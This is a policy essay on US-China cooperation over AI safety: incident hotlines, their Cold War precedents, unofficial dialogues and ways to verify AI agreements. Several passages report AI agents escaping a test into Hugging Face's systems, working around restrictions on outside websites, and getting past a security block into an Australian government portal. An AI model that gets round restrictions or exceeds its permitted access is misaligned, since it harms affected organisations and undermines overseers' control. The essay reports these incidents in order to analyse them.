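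Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons why this was possible. Both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and a lock on a Soviet weapon also protected Americans. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

The locks also do well on the other tests. They add nothing to a weapon's power, and knowing that a lock needs a code does not reveal the code. The Soviet Union could build its own version, so it did not have to trust American parts. The United States would benefit even if it got nothing in return.

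Few AI safety techniques are as easy to separate from the system they protect as a lock is from a weapon. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, usually means changing how developers train it. The closest equivalent to such a lock might be a reliable way to stop an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval. Bucknall and colleagues think a state could share such a technique if doing so revealed no commercial or military secrets.

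### Three agendas for Washington and Beijing

After the American and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, researchers in both countries suggested what to discuss. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose the narrowest agenda in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution in Washington. They want technical experts to compare how they test for and reduce three dangers: AI help with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. The talks would not be a negotiation and would not aim for a treaty or shared norms.

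MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude chip export controls, pressure on China to give up open models (which anyone can download and modify) and Chinese access to American models. Access is sensitive for models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find unknown software flaws. Anthropic has let about 150 organizations in 15 countries use Mythos to protect their systems, but it included no Chinese institutions and refused a request from a Chinese think tank.

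*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026, Carnegie Endowment) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and they would share some of what they learned. This could make systems safer in both countries and correct the assumption that the other side is ignoring safety in order to win. American officials could not simply believe a Chinese assurance, but a detailed conversation would often show whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk.

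Sheehan's rule of thumb for exchanges that might also improve a rival's AI is that a government should probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The illustrative payoffs above support this for states that are already racing. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, two evenly matched states each have an expected payoff of 0.48. If sharing a technique cut that risk by a quarter, to 15%, the state that shared it would gain as long as its chance of winning, initially 50%, stayed above about 46%. If the risk started at 40% and was also cut by a quarter, the state's chance of winning could fall to 39% before sharing left it worse off.

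The rule is less reliable for states that are holding back from a race. In the stag-hunt figures, cutting a lone racer's risk by a quarter, from 35% to about 26%, would raise the payoff from cheating to 0.74, above the 0.70 from mutual restraint. A safety technique that makes an existing race less dangerous can therefore also tempt states to start one.

Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, proposes the broadest agenda in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. It covers misuse by criminals and terrorists, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider social effects such as those on children and jobs. On misuse, Xiao suggests naming types of infrastructure to protect and drawing up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. On malfunctions, a joint working group could discuss testing before release, incident reporting and responsible release. Xiao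 also proposes that agencies designate emergency contact points.

Xiao considers misuse the most promising area, and the two governments' interests overlap there. But by the four tests, misuse is also among the hardest areas, because the details most useful to share are often the most dangerous. Social effects are much safer to discuss, but an agreement on children's chatbots would do little to prevent a catastrophe. The proposals differ on commitments too. A list of unacceptable cyber activities is a shared norm, and MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the talks to pursue shared norms. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus.

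All three proposals include methods of testing for dangerous abilities. These methods are the best place to start, provided the talks cover procedures and leave out the most sensitive questions and techniques.

### Distillation, chips and the case against talking

The main objection to such talks is that China could use them to learn American methods, gain time to catch up or win concessions on chips and market access. Critics can point to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object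 to its scale in this case and to the firms' use of intermediaries to evade geographical limits and other safeguards.

Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released it in September 2025. China rejects the whole accusation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral practice that American companies also use. The ministry threatened to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

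Even if the accusation is correct, it is weak evidence against safety talks. The alleged extraction went through commercial services, which would stay open if the talks stopped. The Chinese side can also help. Xiao cites an incident in which, during a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An open model from Z.ai, one of the six accused firms, helped contain it.

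The dispute could still interfere with safety work. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A Chinese researcher who sent a model thousands of safety questions might look like a distiller and unknowingly receive altered answers.

Chip controls raise the question of bargaining more directly. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to make it harder for Chinese companies to train AI on advanced American chips in other countries. The rule covers data-center customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or certain other places, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that it also requires new licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia,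 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

China's Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and again threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Three days after the rule came out, the presidents still pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The new controls evidently did not prevent this pledge, though pledging cooperation is much easier than sharing technical information.

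Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. This might improve the discussion, but critics fear this kind of delay. If talks took place every three months and both governments held off for a month before each round, Washington would impose no new controls for a third of the year.

Sheehan would refuse to trade chips for safety measures, and thinks the United States should walk away if that trade is all China wants. A government that adopted safety measures only as a concession would probably put little effort into them. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, even Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favors tighter chip controls, believes such controls leave room for safety talks. But McGuire also wants agreements that would somewhat constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American AI.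 Beijing could easily see such agreements as another form of export control.

Former American officials also defend the talks as a source of information. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, argues that the talks show Washington where Chinese AI is succeeding and failing. Chu also mentions learning about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This argument may persuade skeptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little in the talks.

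Talks on Sheehan's model would not give a rival much time, because they would not require anyone to slow down. For the same reason, they cannot produce mutual restraint that might benefit both sides, and Sheehan concedes that they may not be enough. A more ambitious agreement to limit AI training would make safety harder to separate from chips. To check compliance, each side would probably need to know where the other's advanced chips are and who uses them. American officials want the same information to enforce their export controls.

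## Hotlines, incident warnings and unofficial talks

Rivals that share no technology can still warn each other when something goes wrong. If an AI agent built in one country breaks into a power company in another, the second government may mistake the intrusion for an attack and strike back unless the first quickly explains that a test went wrong. An incident channel carries such messages. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up, but they have published no rules for it.

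### How a warning would work, and where it can fail

The two governments would first have to agree on what triggers a warning. One precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. AI incidents are harder to classify, because they range from a chatbot's mistake to a system that nobody can stop.

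*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American negotiators proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. This leaves each government to decide what threatens the other. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, argues that the two sides must first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviors amount to serious loss of control. Officials will stop reading the warnings if the threshold is too low, but if it is too high they will never hear about the near misses that could teach them most.

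EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, wants each country to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. To send a warning, a company would have to notice the problem and tell its government, and officials would then have to decide to tell a rival. The company may delay for fear of lawsuits, and the officials for fear of embarrassment. The affected country may also notice the incident first, so a useful channel would let governments ask whether a strange event came from the other side, as well as report their own incidents. Warnings about open models would be harder still, because the developers usually do not know who is running them.

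Warnings need a standard form so that nobody has to invent one during an emergency. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted after Chernobyl, lists what a warning should contain, including the time, place and nature of the accident, its likely cause and the expected spread of radiation. A warning about an AI incident might cover which model was involved, what it did, which systems it reached, whether it is still running, and how others can recognize and block it.

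The most useful details may be the ones a government least wants to send. If an agent got in through an unknown software flaw, describing the flaw would help both the other side's defenders and its hackers. Since 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours. American officials suspect that some of those reports reach Chinese intelligence, so they would hesitate to tell China about more flaws.

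Military errors are even more sensitive. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state-television report, relays a CNN story about an American intelligence analyst whose chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report. If they had boarded a Chinese ship, a quick explanation could have mattered a great deal, but few navies would volunteer one.

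The recipient must also know that the warning is genuine. AI can now imitate a minister's voice, so a familiar voice on the telephone is weak evidence of who is calling. Governments can exchange encryption keys in person beforehand and send text over a dedicated line. This establishes who sent a message but not whether it is true, so a hostile government could still use the line to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

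An office that receives warnings needs staff on duty at all hours who can read the message, confirm receipt within minutes and reach someone with authority to reply. The United States and the Soviet Union set up permanently staffed Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers under a 1987 agreement, partly so that routine notifications would not depend on busy leaders. A channel for AI warnings could have two deadlines, perhaps 15 minutes to acknowledge a warning and a few hours to give a first answer. With a single deadline for both, officials would be more inclined to stay silent while they worked out what to say.

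Finally, the parties need to agree on what the recipient may do with the information. The recipient will want to protect its own networks and may need to tell the companies that run them. It could also publicize the warning, exploit the flaw or impose sanctions on the developer. A rule limiting the information to defensive use would help, but the sender could enforce it only by sharing less information in the future.

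### Anthropic's October 2026 report as a test

On October 9, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company reported that its model, Claude, had taken unintended actions on real outside websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

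Under the American proposal, these events would probably not have required a warning to China, because minor effects on mainly American websites are hard to describe as a threat to Chinese national security. A trigger based on behavior could have required one, since a model that gets around restrictions on a harmless site might do the same on a dangerous one. Sharing such an event lets the other side look for the same behavior in its own models, which justifies a monthly exchange of technical notes but hardly an urgent alert.

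American state law would probably not have required a report either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition covers certain events that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. Minor actions on outside websites do not obviously qualify. New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline for critical incidents to 72 hours from January 1, 2027, but the deadline does not apply to events outside the definition. The federal government therefore depended largely on what Anthropic chose to disclose and what the affected agencies noticed themselves.

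Even for an event that did qualify, the deadlines would start only when the developer found out. In one of the July cases, police complained of a two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported the incident, according to Fortune's October 2026 account. Suppose a company takes 60 days to notice a serious incident. A California report would be due by day 75 and a New York report by day 63, only 12 days sooner. Better monitoring by developers would speed up warnings through an incident channel more than a shorter legal deadline would.

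The reports would also go to a state government. California may share them with the federal government but does not have to, and neither state requires a company to tell a foreign government. China sets shorter deadlines for some events. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure there have had an hour to report a significant cybersecurity incident. However, those rules apply to the organization whose network was affected, which may not know that an AI model caused the incident.

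CCTV News reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting medical data met a security block, found a way into an Australian government health agency's portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only during a review in August and emailed the Australian authorities on September 10, at least ten days after the discovery. Australia is an American ally. A rival government that found such an intruder in June would have had to interpret the intrusion without an explanation from OpenAI until September.

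### What earlier hotlines and naval rules achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of the main messages from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963, and it opened that August. The line was nicknamed the "red telephone" but used teleprinters. Each side wrote in its own language, and the messages travelled over an encrypted cable. Writing gave translators time to work and left a record. Operators exchanged test messages around the clock.

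Washington and Moscow first made serious use of their hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but could not have known their purpose. Such a channel is most useful when one side sees an alarming event that the other can truthfully explain. The line worked partly because both governments wanted to stay out of the war.

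The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other closely, and some had collided. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. Each side had to give mariners three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and officers from the two navies met every year to review them.

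American officials credited the agreement with a sharp fall in dangerous encounters, though improving relations in the early 1970s may also have contributed. The navies kept using it even after relations worsened again, which suggests that their officers found it valuable. It left disputes to professionals who had a common interest in avoiding collisions. It also limited conduct that both sides could observe, whereas governments cannot observe each other's AI tests in the same way.

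The record with China is less encouraging. On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island with 24 people aboard. The two presidents had had a hotline since 1998, but when American diplomats and officers called their Chinese counterparts, nobody answered for hours. In a system where officials wait for the leadership to settle on a position, those who answer earlier may have nothing they can safely say.

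In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defense ministers. China openly refused, and its Defense Ministry said that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. The line existed and Chinese officials knew who was calling, but they treated an answer as a favor the United States had to earn. China had also suspended several military talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

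Some Chinese strategists defend this reluctance. They compare crisis hotlines to seat belts for a speeding driver, because Washington might operate more aggressively near China if it could count on a call to limit the consequences. This argument is somewhat persuasive for surveillance flights, which one side can choose to stop, but less so for AI accidents, which neither side chooses and which could start in either country. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for regular contact, because officials who exchange routine messages every week are more likely to answer an alarming one.

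### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Official American and Chinese talks on AI grew out of a summit near San Francisco in November 2023. The first meeting took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The delegations discussed the technology's risks and global governance. American officials also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions. The delegations issued no joint statement, and that series of talks had no second round.

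In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that their countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments published this. It remains their clearest agreement on AI, though it covers one decision that neither was known to be planning to hand to a machine.

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nearly nine years (Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). The two sides agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from the Stanford forum DigiChina, were unsure how much the new channels would accomplish.

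The first conversation took place within trade negotiations. On September 20, Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York to discuss economic matters, and their teams also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. It helped that the negotiators already met regularly. But treasury and trade officials do not investigate computer intrusions, so they would need other agencies to run an incident channel. Disputes over tariffs and chips could also disrupt AI discussions held within the trade talks.

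Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and the two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and China's State Council side by side. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) matches the State Council's wording.

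| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The different names come from Trump, who dislikes the word "artificial" and signed an order on September 29 telling the US government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government kept the old one in its published text. This makes little practical difference for now, because the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI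 in general. But an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could later argue that the model involved was not superintelligent in the usual sense.

Neither text defines an incident. According to the Chinese account, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That would be a separate arrangement, and neither government has explained which line they would use for an incident involving military AI.

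Reports conflict on whether the channel is already working. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that he understood it had begun to operate. CCTV News described the result as a regular, institutionalized channel. The two official texts support neither claim, since they contain only an agreement to establish a channel. In a speech on November 10, Bessent again referred to an agreement to set up a direct line, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes found that public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Officials may have exchanged telephone numbers by then, but that alone would leave most of the steps above undone.

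The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." When asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). An incident channel can still work despite this disagreement, because two countries can warn each other without agreeing on who should write global rules. Britain's planned Manchester Compact would extend incident disclosure to a wider group.

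Yuyuan Tantian, citing a person on the Chinese side of the negotiations, reported that both countries planned to work on specific problems in November because the September talks had been so rushed. The commentary lists the right questions for a channel: which events to report, how quickly, what to share, and what should follow if a government fails to report. The last question is the hardest because neither side could fine the other, and cutting off the channel as a punishment would harm both.

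In the November 10 speech, Bessent predicted an alert line and an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, argues for the exchange on testing. Incident reporting begins only after something has gone wrong, so Abiri wants the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

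Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI risks and for keeping AI under human control at all times. Trump spoke of cooperation on "super intelligence", and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

In a CNBC interview the next day, Bessent described a more specific result. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), relies on Bessent alone. The Chinese account contains no such agreement, though Xi's much more general remark about human control is compatible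 with one.

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes beyond the 2024 statement by covering conventional as well as nuclear operations. It may also be weaker, because a human who approves a list of targets in seconds is "involved" but may not be in control. Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major" operations, and the second wording would leave out a drone that chooses its own target in a small clash. Until both governments publish the same words, it is safer to treat the understanding as one participant's report of a conversation.

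It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, and on November 24 Caixin still described the exchange as set for November. Neither government appears to have announced a session since. Officials may have met privately, or they may count the conversations in Shenzhen as the exchange. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents expect to see each other again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. By then they could at least name the offices that will send and receive warnings, which would not require them to agree about the future of AI.

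### What unofficial talks add

In unofficial talks, a retired general can suggest a concession and withdraw it the next day, and a scientist can explain why a proposed check would fail. The participants may then brief officials or, after a change of government, become officials themselves. Unofficial participants cannot make commitments for a state, order a company to report an incident or draw on secret information. Chinese participants often work for institutions close to the government and may repeat its position, while American participants may have little influence with the administration in office.

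The best-known example of unofficial talks is Pugwash, named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. They were responding to a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein on the danger of nuclear war. Pugwash and its co-founder Joseph Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

One Pugwash idea made its way into negotiations between governments. In 1962, the American and Soviet governments could not agree on how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviet government regarded as spying. At a Pugwash conference in London that September, scientists from both countries proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors that could record underground explosions without foreign staff. In December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations in the Soviet Union,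 along with a few inspections a year.

The governments still could not agree on the number of inspections, so the 1963 treaty left out underground tests. The scientists had given them a new option but could not secure a deal. They also had unusually good access to policymakers. Jerome Wiesner, for example, became Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks after attending the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. Today's AI experts cannot count on a similar path into government.

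The longest-running unofficial American-Chinese dialogue on AI and security began in 2019 between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University and has held 14 rounds. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, described its early discussions in paired essays in 2020. Participants had considered which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how humans should supervise such weapons. They also worked on a shared glossary. A shared glossary matters because officials who translate "loss of control" differently could easily misread a warning.

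The talks continued through the pandemic and the period after August 2022 when several official channels were closed. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons deals with a similar subject, but neither government has published anything that credits the talks for it. The United States had already committed itself to human control over nuclear use in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The talks may have helped Chinese officials see why a joint statement would be useful.

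The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they called on states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. The incident channel of 2026 fits that recommendation, but others had the same idea. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told CCTV News of discussions about a "red telephone" for AI, and the idea could also have come from Cold War history.

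The evidence that experts' ideas passed into AI policy is mostly that the policies resemble the experts' proposals and came after them. Better evidence would be a negotiator's account, a draft that officials reused, or a participant who took a proposal into government. Confidential talks rarely produce such evidence, so their influence could be greater than the public record suggests, or much smaller than their organizers believe.

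Unofficial groups could do some of the preparation that the official texts leave out. They could draft a standard warning form in both languages, test it on past incidents such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and run exercises in which one team receives a vague message in the middle of the night. The two governments would then have a draft to amend, but they would have to decide for themselves who answers the hotline.

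## Checking compliance without trust

A warning line carries only what a government chooses to report. An agreement to limit AI would need evidence that the other side cannot simply withhold, and gathering it usually requires governments to let rivals look inside data centers, laboratories or military bases.

### Why openness can defeat a deal

Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also reveal a base's weak points or the state of the country's other forces. The inspecting side might then gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons.

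Suppose one state promises not to build a weapon and another inspects it. Keeping the promise is worth 6 to the first state. Cheating is worth 10 if the inspectors miss it and nothing if they catch it, so the state will keep its promise only if the inspectors would catch cheating at least 40% of the time. The agreement is worth 5 to the inspecting state, which will break it if an attack is worth more. The table gives invented values for two countries, an open one whose weapons plants stand apart from other secrets and a secretive one whose plants are on military bases.

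| Access for inspectors | Chance of catching cheating | Value of attacking the open country | Value of attacking the secretive country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Announced visits | 30% | 3 | 4 |
| Short-notice visits | 50% | 4 | 6 |
| Anywhere, at any time | 90% | 7 | 9 |

Short-notice visits make the agreement work in the open country, because cheating is worth only 5 on average and an attack only 4. In the secretive country, every level of access either leaves too much cheating undetected or makes an attack too attractive, so the two states cannot make the agreement even though both would gain from it.

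Without the trade-off, states in Coe and Vaynman's model can always reach a deal, however tempting cheating is, because they can agree to closer inspection. The model assumes that inspections cost almost nothing and never produce a false alarm, so real negotiations would be harder.

Iraq, for example, had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and this failure contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have needed inspectors. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

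Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on producing nuclear explosive material is easier to check than a ban on turning it into bombs, because the production plants are few, large and slow. The biggest AI data centers resemble those plants, which makes compliance easier to check, but they also hold the models and methods that a rival would most like to steal. Even voluntary disclosure can help competitors. When OpenAI published figures on its training progress in November 2026, its chief scientist acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

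### What an AI agreement would have to check

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), checkers must confirm both that each party used its declared computing as it claims and that it has no undeclared computing.

Take a rule that developers must test every frontier model for help with biological weapons before releasing it widely. Each party would declare its large groups of AI chips and what they ran. The checkers would then have four questions to answer, which Baker and colleagues adapted from the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate:

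- Did the declared chips produce the declared model, using the declared code and data?
- Did that model pass the required tests?
- Did the same data centers also run something large that the party left out?
- Does the party have other data centers, or scattered chips working together, that it never declared?

A determined violator would cheat where the checks are weakest. If the checks would expose a false answer to any of the first three questions 90% of the time but would find a secret data center only 40% of the time, the violator would choose the secret data center, and the chance of detection would be about 40%.

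Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. This keeps inspectors out of universities and homes, but it also means most of the scheme cannot reliably detect smaller projects.

### Six kinds of evidence

They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions without the others.

| Layer | What it measures | What it could reveal | Why it might miss a violation | Readiness |
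|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code, data and models that each chip runs | Little if the chips are secure; models and code if they are not | The chips' own security may fail | Early versions exist, but probably cannot withstand a state |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The data itself, unless its analysis is sealed | Many taps would see only part of the traffic | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
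| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar signals | Little from readings alone; more when checkers rerun the work | Readings are imprecise | Could fit existing chips, but the analysis is unfinished |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees know and choose to report | Secrets outside the agreed subject | Few people may know, or they may stay loyal | Could start soon |
| Interviews | What employees say when questioned | Secrets outside the agreed subject | Employees may lie well | Could start soon |
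| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepts can find | Potentially anything, without consent | Good secrecy may defeat it | Already in use |

The chips themselves would give the most precise evidence. A chip designed for this starts only with approved software, then signs a record of what it ran. A related feature, confidential computing, prevents anyone from seeing or altering a calculation while it runs. One government could use it to test another's model without seeing the model, and the model's owner could not alter the test. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

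However, the chips doing the work would also produce the evidence of what they did, and their makers have usually put speed ahead of security. Intel reported that researchers found 55 flaws in its own and AMD's versions of such features in 2024. Fixing a hardware flaw can mean replacing the chips, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million chips at $30,000 each. Neither the American nor the Chinese government trusts chips from the other's suppliers, which would further complicate an agreement between them.

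Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides can examine a simple sensor and install it beside chips already in use. Power readings show roughly how much work a data center did. Inspectors would compare that amount with the declared work and rerun random parts of the declared work in a jointly guarded computer room, where they control the machines and the owner controls what information leaves. They would also track samples of chips from the factory to the scrapyard to look for undeclared data centers.

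Sensors and taps are imprecise. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% error equals the output of 5,000 chips, which is enough to count as large-scale work under Baker and colleagues' definition. They accept that these tools suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share.

Inspectors can get evidence most easily from employees. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, which suggests that many people might notice a large violation. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, anonymous reports and financial rewards. These measures would probably work better in countries where reporting on the government does not lead to prison. They will work less well as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that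 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to the Chinese technology report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). A company can grant such access to evaluators it chooses. The US and Chinese governments are unlikely to give each other's officials the same access, but they could study how the evaluators protect secrets.

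### Locating chips and testing models

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts more weight on physical access. It compares two ways to locate chips. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could begin immediately, but a government would have to admit the inspectors. Or each chip could report its own location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. This method would reveal only a general location, but it depends on each chip protecting a secret digital key better than current chips probably can.

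Both methods track the chips instead of searching for hidden buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer this because very few companies make advanced chips and developers are getting better at training one model across many sites.

They also suggest checks that would require no access to code. One is to limit how much data can pass between small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could still answer users' questions, because that takes little outside communication, but it could not efficiently join thousands of others to train a large model. This limit is attractive by Coe and Vaynman's test because inspectors would examine cables and switches and learn almost nothing about the models.

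Evaluations are harder to check. The parties must know that they are testing the model the developer uses, that the test leaks nothing, and that it measures what it should. Sealed computing helps with the first two but cannot improve a poor test. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), from the testing organization METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

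Scher and Thiergart believe that governments could verify many agreements even if they needed them very soon. Most of the technology needs years of research, they say, but more access can often make up for what is missing. Because of the trade-off, however, only governments that are already very worried about AI would accept that much access. For the others, the unfinished devices matter a great deal. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, in under two years.

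### How much several layers add

Imperfect checks can be reliable when combined. If three checks each miss 30% of violations and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss the same violation only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

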